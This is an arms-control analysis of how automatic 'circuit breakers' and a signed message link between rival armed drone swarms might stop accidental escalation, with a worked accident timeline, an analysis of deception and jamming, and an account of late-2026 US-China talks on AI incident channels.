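The fullest proposal for an automatic pause is *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, an army officer, Julian Gould, a mathematician, and Jesse Hamilton, a lecturer in military ethics. It starts from the 2010 stock market crash and proposes "circuit breakers" for the battlefield. Arms treaties would require one in every autonomous weapon and AI decision-support system. An "escalation metric" would combine factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too fast, the breakers on all sides would pause or reduce offensive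 action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

This is only a sketch, with no formula for the metric, no threshold and no account of who would measure it. The suggested factors also change over hours or days, while a clash between swarms would take seconds. The two sides would measure them with different sensors, so one side's breaker might trip while the other's did not, which would be worse than having no breakers. An enemy can also see whether missiles have stopped flying, but not whether a targeting program inside a military network has stopped running.

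Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest that the Pentagon's AI office simulate escalation and test possible breakers, which seems the right next step.

Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, comes close to the same idea. In the article by Sisson and colleagues, Sun argues that crisis channels should include technical ways to tell a system failure from a deliberate attack. Sun does not say what the evidence would be. The obvious candidate is data from the faulty weapon, which its owner would be reluctant to send to an enemy.

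### What a direct link would need

With no published design to examine, an invented one has to serve. Two countries each keep a swarm of 100 armed drones near a disputed island, and have agreed on a radio link between the ships that control them. The software may send only these messages:

| Message | Who may send it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Link working** | The software, every second | Nothing. If five seconds pass without one, both swarms move apart |
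| **Vehicle out of control**, with its position | The software | The other side may shoot it down, and neither side treats that as an attack |
| **We have not fired** | The software, in reply to an alarm | The other side's software checks its sensors again |
| **Unintended launch** | The software, for one missile a day | Both sides hold fire for 60 seconds |
| **Pause accepted** | The software | The sender confirms that it is holding fire |
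| **Longer pause** | An officer | Both sides hold fire for ten minutes while their governments talk |

A fixed list of messages avoids translation and arguments over wording. After a US and a Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001, the two governments took 11 days to settle a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry". Governments using such a list would also have to agree that sending "unintended launch" does not admit legal responsibility, because otherwise their lawyers would not let software send it.

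Each message needs a digital signature, so that a third country cannot forge it, and a time and serial number, so that nobody can record and replay it. A computer can check all this in about a thousandth of a second. The signature proves who sent the message, but the message may still be false. The keys should stay on the ships, since an enemy might capture a drone and extract them.

Authority is harder to arrange, because no officer can approve a message within a second. The government has to authorise the software in advance both to admit a mistake and to stop firing, and commanders may object more to letting it stop firing. The software also has to recognise the mistake. If a drone fires because of an electrical fault, the ship's computer finds a launch without a matching order. But if the software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket and orders a launch, the launch matches the order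 and the software detects no error. The list therefore includes the message "we have not fired", which gives the country that has done nothing a chance to correct the other's false alarm before anyone shoots.

The rule for what to do when the link goes silent is as important as any message, because a link that works 99.9% of the time still fails for about 86 seconds a day. If the software treated silence as an attack, it could raise a false alarm every day. In this design, the swarms respond to silence by moving apart, and silence never justifies firing.

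Both sides would keep the signed messages, so neither could later deny having sent one. A neutral body could hold hashes of the messages, as Gubrud and Altmann propose for drone attacks. The software that handles the messages could be public, unlike the swarms' tactics, and each side could test the other's version.

### One accidental shot

The swarms are 10 kilometres apart when a drone from country A fires a missile because of an electrical fault. The missile flies at one kilometre per second.

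| Seconds after launch | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | The drone fires one missile | |
| **0.2** | The software finds no matching order and blocks all other launches | A sensor detects the flash |
| **0.4** | The software sends "unintended launch" | |
| **0.6** | | The software checks the signature and compares the message with its radar, which shows one missile |
| **1** | | The software replies "pause accepted" |
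| **1 to 10** | The software orders the missile to destroy itself, if it can | The target drone turns away, and the ship's guns fire at the missile |
| **10** | | The missile destroys the drone |
| **15** | An alert reaches the duty officer | An alert reaches the duty officer |
| **45** | The officer asks for a longer pause | The officer agrees |

Country B has lost one drone. Without the pause, the two sides would have fired about 570 missiles in 50 seconds at the response rates in the earlier escalation example.

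There is ample time to exchange messages. A radio signal crosses 10 kilometres in a thirtieth of a millisecond, and even a relay through a high-orbit communications satellite takes only about a quarter of a second each way. Country B may keep defending itself against the missile during the pause, because no armed force would accept a pause that prevented it from doing so.

But country B could have held its fire without any message, because it faced one missile rather than an attack by 100 drones. Pakistan did not retaliate in 2022, even though India had told it nothing. The message mainly changes country A's position. Its commanders know they have fired on a rival and may expect a full reply, which gives them a reason to launch everything else first. "Pause accepted" removes that reason within a second. It also gives the two duty officers the same account of events before they speak.

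### Lies, jamming and stolen time

An attacker could send "unintended launch" or "we have not fired" as a trick. Let p be the probability that an alarm is a real attack, a the chance that an innocent country sends its message in time, and f the chance that an attacker sends the same message as a lie. After the message arrives, the probability of a real attack is

p′ = pf / (pf + (1 − p)a)

If p is 50% and a is 90%, the message cuts the probability of an attack to 10% when only one attacker in ten would lie, but leaves it unchanged at 50% when nine in ten would. An attacker has almost nothing to lose by lying, so the second case is the realistic one.

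The agreement therefore has to limit what a country can gain by lying. In the earlier calculation for the swarms, software should fire when the probability of an attack exceeds C / (C + L), where C is the loss from a mistaken fight and L is the extra loss from a late reply. If both are 100 drones, the threshold is 50%. If the pause ends the moment a second missile appears, L falls to about one drone and the threshold rises to 99%. Country B can then wait even if it does not believe the message.

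The limit of one missile a day has the same purpose. Without it, an attacker could fire one missile every 61 seconds, apologise each time, and destroy all 100 drones in under two hours. The scheme also fails when the target is a ship with 300 people on board. If a missile heading for a crewed ship cancelled the pause, the pause would not cover the accident most likely to start a war. If the pause still applied, an enemy could fire one missile at the ship without an immediate response. No rule avoids both problems, so the swarms would have to stay well away from crewed ships.

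Jamming is a problem because an attacker would probably jam the link first, so a broken link is some evidence of an attack. Moving apart is sensible whether the link was jammed or failed because of an ordinary fault. A country might still jam the link to push the other's drones away from the island. It would have to withdraw its own drones too, but that would matter little if it also had crewed ships there.

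A pause also gives both sides time to prepare. A jet drone at 250 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in a minute, more than the distance between the swarms, so the agreement would have to forbid any approach during a pause. Radar could detect an approach, but not whether the other side was reloading or choosing targets, and the surveillance that Brown, Gould and Hamilton would leave running helps with both.

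Their proposal faces this problem on a larger scale, since a country that seized the island in the first ten minutes would welcome a pause immediately afterward. They suggest designing the metric to detect subtler aggression and letting defenders respond in proportion. They are willing to risk short-term defeats for the defenders to keep a skirmish from becoming a war, but a government that had just lost an island would find this hard to accept.

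The link would reveal some tactics. An enemy can infer from a reply after 0.6 seconds how quickly country B's sensors detect a launch, so every reply should go out after the same fixed delay, here one second. An attacker can also predict from the rule about a second missile exactly how the swarm will behave, and one who means to fight will begin with 100 missiles at once. The pause cannot help against such an attack and is not meant to.

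A breach of the pause is, however, easy to detect. The country under fire can see for itself whether the other side has stopped, without inspectors or access to anyone's network. That makes an agreed pause easier to verify than a limit on a targeting system such as Maven. But country B cannot learn whether country A's software will stop when it receives a pause message until a pause is first needed. Peacetime rehearsals, in which both swarms visibly hold position after a test message, would help a little, although country A could change its software the next day.

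### Keeping forces apart or under human control

The alternative is to keep the forces far enough apart that people have time to manage the encounter. The distance needed is the missile's speed multiplied by the time a person needs. For missiles that fly at 1.5 kilometres per second, the top of Altmann's supersonic range, the forces must be 45 kilometres apart if an officer needs 30 seconds, and 180 kilometres apart if the officer needs two minutes. An automated link that needs two seconds would require only 3 kilometres. Forces with short-range missiles could be closer, as long as they stayed out of range of each other.

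A separation rule is simple, and each side can check it by radar without learning anything secret. The objection is that narrow waters may not have room for it. The Taiwan Strait is about 180 kilometres wide, so under a two-minute rule, whenever one side's drones were near their own coast, the other side's would have to stay out of the strait. The United States refused the fixed distances that the Soviet Union wanted in the 1972 agreement because they would have restricted the US Navy. Minimum distances of 10 or 20 kilometres between uncrewed vehicles might be easier to agree on, and would still give software much more time to correct a mistake.

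In the article by Sisson and colleagues, Colin Kahl, an American member of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, instead proposes a pledge by both countries to require human approval for any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as intercepting an aircraft or shadowing a ship. This would stop a swarm from firing at a glint of sunlight, which the link can prevent only if the other side's denial arrives in time and the software accepts it. It would not stop a weapon from firing because of an electrical fault. A rival also could not see whether the rule was in force, and an armed force that expected an attack might abandon it without saying so.

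Kahl also proposes notices of exercises with drone swarms, standard procedures for communicating when an AI system causes unintended effects, and agreed ways to verify voices and texts so that a deepfake cannot pass for an official message. These measures are more practical in the near term than a direct link, and none requires a commander to let software stop a battle.

Keeping forces apart and requiring human approval works better wherever there is time for it, which includes most peacetime encounters. A direct link makes most sense as a backup for automatic defences that must react within seconds, when waiting for an officer would mean losing the ship. This is a much narrower purpose than preventing flash wars in general. Two navies could start with the "vehicle out of control" message alone, because it doesn't require either side to hold fire.

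### Where the US-Chinese talks stood

In late 2026 Washington and Beijing were pursuing two separate communication channels. They agreed on one, for AI incidents, at the Washington summit in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's description of it as a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI) and Beijing's use of the same phrase with "AI". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides would use it to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

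The channel grew out of economic diplomacy. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). This origin may protect the channel from military disputes, as Karson and Koh would hope, but trade officials are not an obvious choice to receive a warning about a drone. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that the real questions were what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end" (quoted in The Straits Times).

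The Chinese and U.S. militaries are holding separate talks about communication between officers. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Chinese statement was a single page with few details. A working group met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to exchange information, but the Pentagon did not describe any specific agreement, according to UA.News.

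Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi also called for closer communication on the safety risks of AI, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents planned to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
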